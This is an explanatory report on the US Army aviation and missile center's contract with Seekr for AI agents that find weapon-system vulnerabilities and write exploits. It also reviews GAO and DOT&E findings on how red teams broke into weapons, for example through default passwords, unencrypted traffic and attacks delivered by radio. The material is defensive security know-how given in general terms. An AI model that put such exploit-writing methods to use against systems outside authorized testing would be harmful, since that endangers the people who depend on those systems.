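# The US Army's Contract with Seekr for AI Agents That Find Weapon-System Vulnerabilities

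## What Seekr announced and what the terms mean

Seekr is a privately held American company that sells artificial intelligence software and hardware to businesses and government agencies. On 28 January 2026 it announced a contract with the Aviation and Missile Center (AvMC), an engineering organization within the US Army's Combat Capabilities Development Command (DEVCOM). Seekr is to supply AI agents that search Army weapon systems for vulnerabilities. AI agents are programs that carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use to make a system fail, behave incorrectly or leak information.

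Almost everything public about the contract comes from Seekr's press release (2026), which consists of four short paragraphs and a note about the company. Seekr doesn't define most of its terms, and several phrases have more than one reasonable reading. How hard the job is depends on which reading is right.

### Three kinds of vulnerability

Seekr's central claim is that its agents will identify "cyber, system, and mission vulnerabilities across AvMC weapon systems". It doesn't define these three terms, and it uses them loosely. Seekr lists only cyber and system vulnerabilities in the release's subtitle, and mentions only cyber ones when it criticizes present methods. The distinction below is therefore a working one, based on ordinary engineering usage and illustrated with an ambulance service.

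A *cyber vulnerability* is a flaw in software or in a network, such as a bug that crashes an ambulance service's dispatch program whenever a caller's address is longer than the programmers expected. A *system vulnerability* lies in the way components depend on each other, and it can exist even if every component works as designed. For example, if all the ambulances' radios rely on a single mast, losing the mast cuts off radio contact with the whole fleet. A *mission vulnerability* is a way for either kind of weakness to stop the organization from doing its task. The dispatch bug is only a nuisance if dispatchers can fall back on telephones and paper maps, but if they have no fallback, it stops them from sending ambulances and should be fixed first.

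Each of these requires different information. An analyst can find the crash by reading or running the program, but needs a diagram of the whole radio network to find the lone mast, and needs to know what dispatchers actually do under pressure to judge the effect on patients. Seekr has therefore promised much more than a scan of Army code for bugs.

### Whose weapon systems

The phrase "AvMC weapon systems" is odd, because AvMC supplies engineering to the offices that buy weapons and run weapon programs, but does neither itself. The center, at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, does research, development and life-cycle engineering for aviation and missile systems, according to the U.S. Army's *DEVCOM Aviation & Missile Center* (2019). "Life-cycle" means that its engineers stay involved after a weapon enters service. For example, they assess how every modification to an Army aircraft affects flight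 safety, according to the U.S. Army's *Aviation & Missile Center spearheads today’s technology for future forces*.

Katie Davis Skelley, of the center's public affairs office, gives an example closer to Seekr's task in a review of the center's work, *Year brought personnel challenges, technical milestones* (Skelley, 2025). She reports that the center's software directorate set up a team for the Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System, a network that lets any connected sensor guide the best available weapon. The team updates software and tests hardware before units receive the equipment. It does this at the project office's request, which is how the division of labor generally works.

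The Portfolio Acquisition Executive for Fires buys and manages the Army's missiles. "Fires" is the Army's word for artillery, rockets and missiles. The Army created this office in late 2025 by merging two older organizations, one of them the Program Executive Office Missiles and Space. Kienzle (2025) explains in *A New Chapter in Army Acquisition* that the portfolio executive gives strategic direction and subordinate executives run the individual programs. He lists AvMC among the supporting partners, alongside the similarly named but separate Aviation and Missile Command. Kienzle (2026) reports in *Portfolio Acquisition Fires Activates Three Capability Program Executives (CPEs)* that the subordinate executives for defensive, offensive and integrated fires took up their posts on 17 February 2026. This was about three weeks after Seekr's announcement.

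A purchase shows the difference in scale and kind. Ames (2025) reports in *U.S. Army awards $9.8 billion contract, enhancing readiness and lethality* that in September 2025 the Program Executive Office Missiles and Space and an Army contracting command settled the terms of a $9.8 billion order with Lockheed Martin for 1,970 interceptors and associated hardware. AvMC's part in such a program is technical. It provides the science and engineering, and the portfolio executives execute the programs, according to the center's standard description of itself in Skelley (2026), *Center’s Fort Eustis footprint welcomes new commander, salutes retiring colonel*.

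"AvMC weapon systems" therefore most likely means the systems that AvMC's engineers support, which could be almost any Army missile or helicopter. If an agent finds a real flaw, AvMC can report it and help design a repair, but the office running the program presumably decides whether to pay for the repair and when to install it.

The center was also shrinking when it took Seekr on. Skelley reports that it went from 3,338 civil servants to 2,550 by the end of 2025, a loss of nearly a quarter of the workforce. That might help explain an interest in automated analysis, though neither Seekr nor the center has drawn the connection, and no breakdown shows whether the cuts included people who look for cyber flaws. The center's director, James Kirsch, told Skelley that a 70% solution within a year is better than a 90% one three or four years later, so the center may well accept an imperfect tool.

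### Patriot and THAAD

Seekr names Patriot and THAAD, two well-known missile defense systems, as examples of what current practice puts at risk. It says that relying on manual analysis, in which people work through code and designs themselves, lets cyber vulnerabilities go undetected and so raises the risk to "current assets such as Patriot" and THAAD batteries. Seekr does not say that the contract covers either system, so it is unknown whether an agent will ever examine a Patriot battery. Air defense of some kind is probably within the contract's scope, because the release's title refers to missile defense and Seekr's president, Rob Clark, speaks in it of "missile defense and aviation assets".

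Patriot is a mobile, ground-based system that shoots down aircraft, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles. A battery combines a radar, a control station and several launchers. The $9.8 billion order was for one of its interceptors, the PAC-3 MSE.

Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) complements Patriot by defending a larger area against ballistic missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) System* (2026) gives its reported range as 150 to 200 kilometers. Its interceptors are "hit-to-kill", meaning they destroy incoming missiles by colliding with them. A battery has about 90 soldiers, six truck-mounted launchers with eight interceptors each, one radar, and a fire control and communications component. Soldiers operate THAAD, but the interceptor belongs to the Missile Defense Agency, a separate part of the Department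 of Defense, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Awards $400M for THAAD Interceptor Boost Motors* (2026). THAAD is therefore a further step removed from AvMC's control.

Both systems illustrate the three-way distinction. A battery is a set of computers joined by data links, so it can have software flaws. It also depends on a single radar. Its job is to defend a particular place, so a flaw or dependency matters only if it could weaken that defense.

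Seekr gives no figures for how much analysts miss, and government audits and operational tests are a better guide to that than a vendor's announcement. Seekr also says that undetected cyber vulnerabilities raise the risk from electronic warfare, which is the jamming or deceiving of radars and radios, but it doesn't explain how. An adversary can jam a radar even when the radar's software has no flaws. Seekr may mean the software that controls how a radar responds to jamming.

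### How the agents are supposed to work

A *large language model* (LLM) is an AI model trained on large amounts of text and code that produces text and code in response to input. For example, it can explain what a page of a program does. An *AI agent* is an LLM run in a loop with tools, so it can plan steps, act, read the results and continue. An agent asked why a program crashes can open the code, run the program, read the error message, change the input and run it again.

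Seekr will build its agents with SeekrFlow, which it calls an "AI Operating System". In its documentation, Seekr describes SeekrFlow as a platform on which organizations build, customize and run AI models and agents. For example, a manufacturer could load its repair manuals, adapt a model to them and set up an agent that answers mechanics' questions. Customers can run SeekrFlow in Seekr's cloud, in their own data center, or on "air-gapped" machines, which have no connection to outside networks. Air-gapped machines would suit secret weapon data, but Seekr has not disclosed where the Army's agents will run.

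SeekrFlow is a platform, not a model. Seekr's website shows a library of models from Google, Meta, OpenAI, Mistral and Microsoft that customers can adapt, so the platform's name doesn't identify which LLM the Army will get.

Adapting a model means *fine-tuning* it, or training an existing model further on data from one field. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own discharge letters so that the model's drafts follow the hospital's format. Seekr's *Fine-tuning*, a page of the documentation dated October 2026, covers several methods. The standard one trains the model on pairs of questions and answers, adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Another method scores the model's own attempts against reference answers and rewards the better ones. In principle, the scoring method suits a search for flaws, because a test can often show whether a reported flaw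 is real. Both methods need examples, which for weapon software would be past flaws and their analyses. Seekr has not said whether the Army will provide any.

According to the release, the resulting models will find vulnerabilities and "synthetically generate novel exploits". An *exploit* is code, or a sequence of inputs, that uses a vulnerability and so proves that it is real. For the ambulance service's dispatch program, the overlong address is the exploit. "Synthetically" presumably means that the model writes the exploit. "Novel" could mean either new code for a weakness that engineers already know about or an exploit for a weakness that nobody had found, which is a much greater achievement.

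Defenders can generate exploits to identify *false positives*, which are reported vulnerabilities that turn out not to be real. A scanner might flag the dispatch program for failing to check the length of addresses when the telephone system has already cut them short. Each false positive takes up an analyst's time. Seekr's *Transforming Cyber with Agentic AI*, an undated marketing sheet that does not mention the Army contract, describes a product that uses exploits for this purpose. Its agent has 17 code scanners and 22 analysis and debugging tools, and it searches both source code and compiled programs. It forms a hypothesis about a flaw, develops an exploit and tests it, then confirms or rejects the finding.

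Seekr says in the sheet that this eliminates false positives. A successful exploit is strong evidence of a real flaw, at least if the test setup behaves like the real equipment. A failed exploit is much weaker evidence that there is no flaw, because the agent may have written a bad exploit. A tool that discards whatever it cannot exploit will give analysts a list with fewer false positives, but it may also discard real flaws.

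### Who would use the results

The release mentions two uses. *Threat modeling* is working out who might attack a system, how, and with what effect. The ambulance service might conclude that its most likely attacker is a criminal gang seeking a ransom, that the gang would get in through a staff member's email, and that the worst result would be a day without dispatch. *Threat emulation* tests this model. Testers, called a red team, attack using the gang's known methods, while the defenders, or blue team, try to notice and stop them.

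Seekr says its agents will let the Army's threat-emulation teams model adversaries' tactics "where milliseconds matter". The phrase more likely refers to the weapons under test, whose computers have to react that fast, than to the agents, because an LLM usually needs far longer than a few milliseconds to write a sentence. If so, the agents prepare attacks beforehand, and people run them in tests.

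Seekr also promises to cut the time, cost and resources needed to mitigate threats, but it gives no baseline. After a flaw is found, engineers must still design the repair, test it and get it to units in the field. Agents could save a great deal if the search is the slow part, but if repairs are slower, faster searching would mostly add to the backlog of flaws waiting to be fixed.

### What Seekr did not disclose

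*Seekr Secures Army Contract for AI-Driven Weapons Systems Vulnerability Analysis*, from the trade outlet ExecutiveBiz, largely restates the release and adds no contract terms. It also mentions two Army contracts that Seekr won in 2025 under Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a US program that funds small firms in phases, from feasibility to a prototype to later use. Seekr does not say whether the AvMC contract grew out of those earlier awards.

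The other gaps in the public account are basic ones:

- Seekr gives no value and no duration. A few months' trial and a program lasting several years would both fit its description.
- It does not state the type of contract, which would help to show whether the Army is paying for research, a prototype or a working service.
- It names no weapon system as a subject of the work.
- It does not identify the underlying model. LLMs differ widely in how well they find flaws, and they improve from month to month, so this matters more than the name of the platform.
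- It does not describe what data the agents will see. Source code, compiled programs, design documents, a simulator and a real launcher on a test range would each allow a different kind of search.
- It sets out no measure of success, such as the number of confirmed flaws, the share of false positives or the hours saved compared with human analysts.

There is also no known Army statement about the contract. The only named person who describes its purpose is Clark, Seekr's president.

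## What contract and company records show

Seekr's announcement omits the contract's value, duration and type. These details might appear on USAspending, which lists federal contracts of every kind, or on sbir.gov, which covers awards under the SBIR program and has a *Portfolio* page where anyone can search past awards by company. Web searches for Seekr's name, its federal registration number and the most likely research topic turn up no page for the AvMC contract on either site. This is only weak evidence that no record exists, because search engines index only part of large databases. No contract number is known, so anyone who wants the terms has to infer them.

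Fairly good indirect evidence suggests that the contract is for a feasibility study lasting about six months and costing about $250,000, which would be far smaller than Seekr's announcement implies. In late 2024 the Army asked small firms for a tool very like the one Seekr describes, and the totals of Seekr's federal awards could include a contract of the size the Army was offering.

### The Army's request for a similar tool

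Under the SBIR program, small firms compete for money to work on technical problems, each set out in a short description called a topic. In November 2024 the Army published topic A254-006, "Large Language Models for System Security Engineering Analysis". System security engineering means designing a system so that attacks on it fail or do little harm. *Army SBIR|STTR unveils three funding opportunities in November 2024* (Smoot, 2024) gives the official terms as a Phase I award of at most $250,000 for at most six months. Firms had until 8 January 2025 to apply.

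The fullest known account of the technical work is *Large Language Models for System Security Engineering Analysis*, a summary by Sweetspot, a company that helps firms find government contracts. Smoot doesn't describe this work. According to the summary, the Army wanted a specialized LLM to help assessment teams find and model vulnerabilities in aviation and missile systems. The model was meant to combine language processing with code analysis and outperform existing analysis tools. Both red teams and blue teams would use its output.

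The work had two phases. In Phase I, a firm would study whether the idea was feasible and identify the data it needed, along with "weapon system prototypes", presumably to use as test subjects. Over the 24 months of Phase II, the firm would train a prototype model in a controlled environment, focusing on generating exploits for aviation or missile systems. The Army would review the work along the way.

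Much of this reappears in Seekr's release:

| | Army topic, as Sweetspot summarizes it | Release by Seekr |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | "aviation and missile systems" | "missile defense and aviation assets" |
| Threats | "both traditional and AI-based threats" | Cyber threats and "adversarial AI threats" |
| Technology | A specialized LLM | "Agentic AI models" that Seekr will build and fine-tune |
| Output | Models of vulnerabilities, then exploits | Threat models and "novel exploits" |
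| Users | Red and blue teams | "Threat-emulation teams" |
| Stage of the weapons | In development | "Current platforms" and "systems of the future" |

Some of these similarities mean little, because almost any military cybersecurity contract could mention red teams and vulnerabilities. Far fewer would be with the Army's aviation and missile center and involve a model trained specifically to write exploits for aviation and missile systems. The topic would also account for the "adversarial AI threats" that Seekr mentions in the release without explaining them.

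There are reasons for doubt. The Army wanted to catch weaknesses early, while a weapon was still in development, but Seekr talks first about batteries already in service. Seekr also doesn't mention SBIR in the January release, although it advertised the program prominently when it won two earlier awards. And AvMC had another way to buy from the company, since Seekr says SeekrFlow is "awardable" in the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, a Defense Department catalog of AI products that offices can buy without running a new competition.

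The contract still probably came from topic A254-006. An award record naming both Seekr and the topic number would confirm this.

### What Seekr's other awards imply about its size

Seekr, based in Reston, Virginia, is fairly new to federal work. It registered as a government contractor in March 2023, according to Sweetspot's *SEEKR TECHNOLOGIES INC*, a directory page compiled from federal award data. As of May 2026, the page listed five awards to the company worth $2,636,868 in total: three from the Army together worth $2,496,719, one from the Navy worth $139,649, and one from the Missile Defense Agency worth $500. The $500 award is probably the token minimum on a framework contract, under which an agency may or may not place orders later.

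The two best-documented awards are the SBIR contracts that Seekr (2025) announced in May 2025. One was a "Direct to Phase II" award, which lets a firm skip the feasibility study. Under it, Seekr is working with Project Linchpin, an Army effort to standardize how the service tests and supplies AI. The company promised language models that would detect bias, correct inaccuracies, combine different types of data and summarize complex material for staff in fields such as intelligence and logistics.

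This description closely follows an Army topic numbered A244-064. The match is firmer than the one for A254-006 because Starbridge, a company that tracks government purchasing, lists a Seekr contract under A244-064, effective 1 April 2025. The topic's text, in HigherGov's *Dynamic Generative Large Language Model (LLM) for Continuous Situational Awareness*, limits a contract to $2 million and 18 months. A full-length contract would have ended around the start of October 2026.

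The other May 2025 award was a Phase I contract for AI that soldiers could use in places with little computing power or connectivity. Seekr listed translation, summarization and question answering among the capabilities it would provide. The wording resembles a broad Army call for AI proposals listed in Granted AI's *Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Focused Open Topic*, though no award record confirms the link. Neither 2025 contract involved looking for flaws in weapons. They are evidence that the Army thought Seekr could do useful work with language models, which is a different skill from finding vulnerabilities.

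Sweetspot doesn't give the value of each Army award, but the totals narrow the possibilities. The two of the five awards still active in May 2026 were worth a combined $1,999,051. One was almost certainly the Direct to Phase II contract. If the other was the $500 award, the Phase II contract was worth $1,998,551, just under its $2 million limit. That leaves $498,168 of the Army total for the other two Army awards, an average of about $249,000. With any other pairing, at least one Army award would be well above the $250,000 limit for Phase I.

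About $249,000 is a typical price for an Army Phase I contract. Orbitswarm, a San Francisco firm, won a contract worth up to $249,988 for six months' work on radar signal processing, according to HigherGov's *W5170125CA291*. The contract's topic, A254-010, came from the same annual series as A254-006. Organic Robotics Corporation won $249,034 under another topic in that series, according to HigherGov's *W5170125CA237*.

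One of Seekr's two smaller Army awards is presumably the Phase I contract from May 2025, and the other could well be the AvMC contract. The dates are consistent with this. Orbitswarm's award came in September 2025, and Organic Robotics worked from 7 August 2025 to 6 February 2026. If Seekr was on a similar schedule, its contract would have expired by May 2026, which would explain why Sweetspot didn't count it as active. Seekr would also have announced the contract when the work was nearly over.

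This reconstruction could be wrong, because the third Army award may be for something else or the AvMC contract may be missing from the data. Seekr (2026) refers to "existing Army and SOCOM wins" in a February 2026 release about a new executive, but Sweetspot lists no award from SOCOM (US Special Operations Command). Either the directory leaves out some of Seekr's government work, or Seekr counts things other than direct contracts as wins. The dollar figures are obligations, the sums that the government has legally committed so far, and can be lower than a contract's full value.

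Still, $250,000 is the best available estimate. If an engineer costs an employer $250,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for two engineers for six months. In that time they could produce a good feasibility study and perhaps a demonstration on a small piece of software, but they could not examine the Army's missiles and helicopters.

### What an SBIR award commits the government to

In Phase I, the government pays a firm to establish an idea's technical merit, feasibility and commercial potential, according to HigherGov's definitions. The Army doesn't promise to buy anything afterward. The work required in Phase I of A254-006 was a study, so a firm could complete it without running an agent on any weapon's software. Training the model to generate exploits came in Phase II.

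Seekr wrote its release almost entirely in the future tense, stating that SeekrFlow "will build and fine-tune" models that generate exploits. If the contract is a Phase I award, the release describes what Seekr hopes to do under a later contract that the Army may never sign.

Phase II pays for further research and usually a prototype. The government bases funding on Phase I results, and typically only firms that completed Phase I can apply. Direct to Phase II is the exception, for solutions that the U.S. Army's *Army awards small businesses for innovation in AI, machine learning, sensors* describes as "more mature and ready for demonstration".

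The Army let firms go straight to Phase II under A244-064, reasoning that models such as GPT-3 had already shown they could summarize text and answer questions. It offered A254-006 only as a Phase I topic, although Smoot lists another topic in the same notice, on wireless data transfer, that allowed direct entry to Phase II. In late 2024, then, the Army apparently thought that using LLMs for weapon security still needed a feasibility study, and it offered the contract on that basis. AI has improved a great deal since, so the Army's view then is weak evidence of what is feasible now.

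Even a finished Phase II prototype may not be ready for use. Under A244-064, for example, the Army asks firms to test their prototypes on "representative/surrogate data sets", meaning data that stand in for real data. A vulnerability finder that works on stand-in software could fail on a real launcher's code, which may be older, less well documented and written for unusual hardware.

In Phase III, an agency puts the technology to use or buys it in quantity. The Defense Logistics Agency, which runs its own SBIR topics, sets no limit on the money or time a firm can request in Phase III, according to HigherGov's *STRIKE AI* (2026). In April 2026 the Army awarded Sagetech Avionics a ten-year Phase III contract worth up to $248.5 million to produce a transponder that identifies Army aircraft as friendly, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Awards Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) Phase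 3 $248.5M IDIQ* (2026).

A Phase III contract can also lead to very little spending. Federal Compass' *Army Award* describes one that the Aviation and Missile Center itself gave to a California firm, Urbineer, in August 2024. The contract had a ceiling of $9.5 million, the most the center could spend, but the center had committed none of it at the time of the record. Companies' announcements often give only the ceiling.

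Many projects stop between the prototype and regular use. The Army calls this gap the "Valley of Death" and created a program called CATALYST to help firms cross it. Firms that have reached Phase II can receive up to $1 million over six to 12 months if they present a clear plan for getting the technology into service, according to the U.S. Army's *Army SBIR CATALYST Award Ignites New Era of Innovation and Collaboration*.

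A firm that did the early research also cannot count on follow-on work. G2 Ops, a small Virginia company, protested when the government ordered cloud-migration services for the Naval Sea Systems Command from Amazon and Microsoft. It argued that the work relied on technology from its own SBIR projects, so the government had to give it a Phase III award. The Government Accountability Office, which rules on disputes over federal contracts, denied the protest over the Amazon order in part and dismissed the rest, and it denied the protest over the Microsoft order.

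Winning a Phase I award still suggests that reviewers found something credible in the proposal, because the competition can be stiff. The government received 65 bids for the contract that Organic Robotics won, for example. But the reviewers were judging a proposal rather than a finished tool. The Army can also fund several firms on the same topic, as it did when it chose two companies to work on circuit breakers, so Seekr may have had rivals working on the same problem for the Army.

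### What is known about the platform's performance

SeekrFlow is a general-purpose platform, so Seekr's record in other fields is relevant only if the skills carry over. *SNC, Seekr Partner on AI-Enabled Defense Capabilities* (Edwards, 2026) lists SeekrFlow's main functions as secure data ingestion, model training, agent orchestration and real-time decision support. Ingestion means loading a customer's documents and other data in a form a model can use. Orchestration means dividing a job among several agents and passing results between them.

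For AvMC, engineers would presumably start by loading code, design documents and reports of past flaws. They would then fine-tune a model on this material and assign agents to different parts of the search. One agent might read code, another write test inputs, and a third check whether a suspected flaw was real. Analysts would then review the findings.

The platform provides the supporting infrastructure, which is useful but can't make up for poor data or a model that analyzes code poorly.

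Seekr cites no outside test of SeekrFlow in its announcements of the 2025 awards, the AvMC contract or the February 2026 appointment. Its closest thing to a performance figure is a claim, in a headline on its website, that its agents cut the time needed to audit 401(k) retirement plans by 90%. Seekr developed those agents with Stephano Slack, so the figure isn't independent. Auditing is also quite different from vulnerability analysis, because auditors check records against known rules, while vulnerability analysts often look for mistakes that nobody has described before.

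According to another headline on the same page, CB Insights, a market research company, named Seekr among its top 50 defense technology startups. The ranking may be some indication of Seekr's business prospects, but it is not a test of whether the company's product can find flaws.

Seekr's main selling point is that its AI is "explainable", meaning that users can see how a model reached its answer. This would help an analyst decide which reported flaws to look at first. It matters less once an agent has produced a working exploit, because the analyst can test the exploit by running it, while even a clear explanation can be wrong.

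### What Seekr did after the announcement

Four weeks after announcing the AvMC contract, Seekr hired Joel Babbitt, a retired Army colonel, as vice president for Army and SOCOM programs. Babbitt came from the communications company Viasat. Before that, he had been the program executive officer for special operations warrior systems, overseeing ten offices that develop and buy equipment. He had also led the development and fielding of secure Wi-Fi for Army units.

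Someone with this background knows how the military buys technology, which is useful to a company trying to move from small research awards to large programs. Seekr says his job is to build on its existing wins and scale them "across key defense programs". The announcement doesn't mention AvMC or any results from the vulnerability work. His stated experience is in networks, satellite communications and electronic warfare, and he wasn't hired to find software flaws.

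Seekr also seeks government customers through other companies. In August 2025 it announced a partnership with ORI, a federal contractor and reseller, to sell its AI to the US government. It has announced similar arrangements with PCI Government Services and GDIT. These partnerships may help Seekr sell software without winning many contracts in its own name, which is another reason not to treat the $2.6 million in the directory as a full measure of its government business.

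The largest of the later moves was a partnership with SNC, an aerospace and defense company in Sparks, Nevada. SNC (2026) announced on 25 June that SeekrFlow would become the core AI platform for joint products, starting with tools that help aircrews make decisions. According to Edwards, the tools would use live data to rank threats and suggest courses of action. Later uses might include surveillance and defense against drones. Both chief executives, Fatih Ozmen of SNC and Pat Condo of Seekr, sit on the steering committee that oversees the partnership.

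Edwards does not list vulnerability analysis as a use. The partnership could increase the need for the kind of tool AvMC wants, because an AI system that advises a pilot is another piece of software an adversary could attack or deceive. The partnership suggests that Seekr sees its main market as helping soldiers and aircrews make decisions, which was also the subject of its larger Army award in 2025.

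No result or follow-on award from the AvMC contract is publicly known as of December 2026. This doesn't mean the work failed, since the Army would have good reason to keep a list of flaws in its missiles secret, and a company might not announce a modest extension. If the contract was a six-month Phase I award, it has ended by now, even if the work didn't begin until the day of the announcement.

A Phase II award under A254-006 would be the most informative next development, because it would mean that Army reviewers had seen the feasibility study and thought the idea worth a prototype. A 24-month Phase II contract signed at the end of 2026 would run until the end of 2028, and the Army would not have a finished prototype to judge until then.

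## What audits and operational tests found in weapon systems

Seekr says relying on manual analysis lets cyber vulnerabilities in weapons go undetected. Public evidence supports part of this. Government testers found serious flaws in nearly every major weapon program they tested between 2012 and 2017, and they very probably missed others. But they often got into the systems quickly with simple tools, and they used some flaws that earlier testers had already reported.

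Two government bodies supply most of the evidence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. The Defense Department's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently assesses whether new weapons work before units receive them. In an operational test, soldiers use a weapon in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. In the cyber part, a red team attacks the weapon while the soldiers try to do their job.

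### The 2018 audit

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) is the most detailed public account of how such attacks went. GAO's auditors read test reports from 2012 to 2017 on selected weapons and interviewed officials from nine program offices, the military's test organizations and the National Security Agency. They found that nearly all the major programs operationally tested in those years had cyber vulnerabilities serious enough to threaten the weapon's mission.

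Testers often broke into weapon systems easily. Two testers needed an hour to enter one system and a day to take full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several programs had installed commercial or open-source software without changing the default password, so testers looked it up on the internet. One program had properly limited what ordinary users could do, but its system sent internal messages unencrypted, so any user could read an administrator's password and log in with it.

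Once inside, one team could watch operators' screens live and manipulate the system. Another displayed a message telling operators to insert two quarters to continue. Operators often failed to notice an attack. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". When a team rebooted a system in the middle of its work, the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed.

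These results are old and deserve somewhat less weight now, because most of the weapons were still in development and program offices had a chance to fix the flaws before units received them. GAO also withheld the weapons' names, so nobody outside government can tell whether any was an Army missile or helicopter.

The weaknesses also differ from the kind that Seekr emphasizes. A checklist is enough to find a default password, without an AI model that writes novel exploits. But the testers had little time and took the easiest way in, so their results are poor evidence of whether subtler flaws in the code are rare or numerous.

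Program officials often didn't believe the results. Many told GAO that their systems were secure, citing the protections they had installed, though some of these systems had never had a cyber assessment. Others objected that testers received more information about the design than an enemy would have. Test organizations and the National Security Agency replied that the extra information makes up for the far greater time and money a real adversary has. The same dispute could arise over an AI agent that finds a flaw by reading source code. The same reply would apply equally well, as long as someone also checks that an attacker could reach the flaw.

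### Cyber tests since then

DOT&E's newest annual report, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The office judged the survivability of 12 systems, meaning their ability to withstand attack and keep working. It rated six as survivable, two as partly survivable and four as not survivable. The shortfalls were mainly due to cyber vulnerabilities.

This rate is higher than in the previous nine years, when DOT&E rated 40 of 132 systems (30%) as survivable, but the difference could easily be luck. If the true rate were still 30%, six or more of 12 systems would be rated survivable about one time in eight. The office also judges different weapons each year, and survivability covers physical attacks as well as cyber ones. Still, the figures are good evidence that serious cyber flaws continue to reach operational testing, years after GAO's audit.

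DOT&E also sends red teams into military exercises to attack networks and systems that units already use. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* lists 45 such assessments in fiscal 2021, and its *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* lists 49 in fiscal 2022. The assessments cover networks and missions as well as equipment, so these totals are not counts of weapons tested.

In fiscal 2023, DOT&E found that "relatively simple" cyberattacks delivered by radio caused critical disruptions to missions. This may explain Seekr's claim that undetected cyber flaws raise the risk from electronic warfare. A radio or radar passes the signals it receives to software, so an attacker might reach the software through the antenna. GAO warned about this route in 2018, after several program officials told its auditors that their weapons were safer than other systems because they typically had no direct connection to the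 internet.

### Patriot, THAAD and missile defense

Patriot and THAAD are part of the US missile defense system, which links radars, interceptors and command networks around the world. The Missile Defense Agency is responsible for making the parts work together. The *Missile Defense System (MDS)* chapter of DOT&E's annual report lists cyberattack among the system's five main challenges, as it did the year before.

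The chapter's most important cyber finding is DOT&E's statement that nobody has rigorously tested the whole system in realistic conditions. The system has an "extensive cyber-attack surface", meaning many points where an attacker could try to get in. A realistic test would need soldiers operating several weapons and radars at once to show how an attack on one part affects the defense. The agency has struggled to run these tests at the planned scale because other tests ran late, equipment was unavailable, and it decided that some parts could not be tested in their current configuration.

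Tests of single parts do take place. DOT&E lists 22 missile defense test events for fiscal 2025, of which three were cyber tests:

- In October 2024 the agency tested a long-range radar and the command network that links the system's parts.
- In July 2025 it tested an AN/TPY-2 radar that was in operational use. THAAD batteries use this model of radar.
- Also in July 2025, the Space Force tested an early-warning radar in England against attackers with physical access to the site.

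In the first two tests, testers looked for flaws with the help of the people who run the system (a cooperative assessment). A red team then attacked as an enemy would (an adversarial assessment). DOT&E's staff observed only the October test. The office doesn't publish the results of any of the three, and its fuller assessment of missile defense is in a classified report.

The Missile Defense Agency keeps updating THAAD's software and hardware in response to real attacks, such as those on Israel. In its public remarks, DOT&E says that these updates should go through appropriate operational testing. It also repeats its advice from the previous year that the agency should finish cyber testing before delivering new versions to units. The repetition suggests that the agency sometimes delivers them before that testing is finished.

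DOT&E has less information on Patriot, which the Army manages, because it doesn't have access to the Army's data for assessing the system's performance. It mentions this lack of access just after discussing Patriot's use in Ukraine, so it may mean only combat data. Elsewhere in the annual report, DOT&E says its intelligence specialists supplied information on real cyber threats for tests of Patriot's command and control network. That network is therefore being tested against realistic attacks, but the results aren't public. These entries neither confirm nor refute Seekr's suggestion that undetected flaws put Patriot and THAAD batteries at risk.

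The Army's new air-defense command network, which AvMC's software engineers help to maintain, has a similar public record. In its fiscal 2024 entry, DOT&E kept the evaluation from its classified March 2023 report and again urged the Army to complete the corrections recommended there and demonstrate that they work. It doesn't say publicly whether any of the deficiencies were cyber flaws. *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* (Pierce, 2025) reports that the network did well in a missile flight test in October 2025, but that result isn't evidence that the network can keep out an attacker.

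### Why weapons are hard to test

Testers rarely get enough time. Defense officials told GAO that most cyber assessments last from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its system. A determined adversary could spend months or years. DOT&E has noted that longer tests generally find more vulnerabilities. The shortage of time is probably the best argument for AI agents in the public record, because an agent could work on a copy of the software for weeks without taking a launcher away from its unit.

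Working on the real equipment is difficult for other reasons too. There may be few test units, and commanders need the weapons in service. Attacks can also do damage. In some of the tests GAO reviewed, even a basic scan to see what was on a system shut parts of it down. One team had to stop for safety reasons. Testers can use a laboratory copy instead, but then they may have to simulate the weapon's links to other systems and could miss flaws in the real links.

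Much of the software is *embedded*, meaning it runs inside equipment such as a pump or radar rather than on an ordinary computer. A warship, for example, may use small industrial controllers to run its engines and fire-suppression equipment. Engineers designed such controllers for places where everyone with access was trusted, so many have no security features. Defense officials told GAO that program offices may not know which controllers their weapons contain. The tests in the 2018 audit generally left these components out.

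Ownership also restricts testing. In one test, the weapon relied on the contractor's corporate network, which the testers had no permission to attack. Similar restrictions remained in 2025, when DOT&E considered testing adequate for only 16 of the 26 systems whose tests it reviewed. The limitations it listed included networks and subsystems that were off-limits to cyber testing.

The government may also lack a weapon's source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Analysts then have to work from the compiled version, which is made for machines and much harder to understand. This would probably make the search harder for Seekr's agents, though it wouldn't necessarily stop them.

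Secrecy limits what engineers can learn from one another. GAO found that the department had difficulty sharing information about vulnerabilities, even within a single program. Secrecy could also hamper Seekr, because the best examples for fine-tuning its models are likely to be classified. Unclassified results have become harder to find too, because DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to the watchdog group POGO, which has archived the reports.

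### A shortage of testers

DOT&E has complained for years that it has too few people to imitate advanced attackers. In fiscal 2022, it blamed "persistent resource and personnel shortfalls" for limits on its red-team assessments. In its newest annual report, it says that the department still needs more trained cyber testers and red teams, and that the teams need more skills in areas including cloud systems, unusual network protocols, radio data links, and the use of AI in attack and defense.

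Since then the office has shrunk. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examines a reorganization that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in May 2025. Hegseth cut DOT&E from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support within a week, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By September 2025 the number of posts had risen to 45. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing, merged with others or ended.

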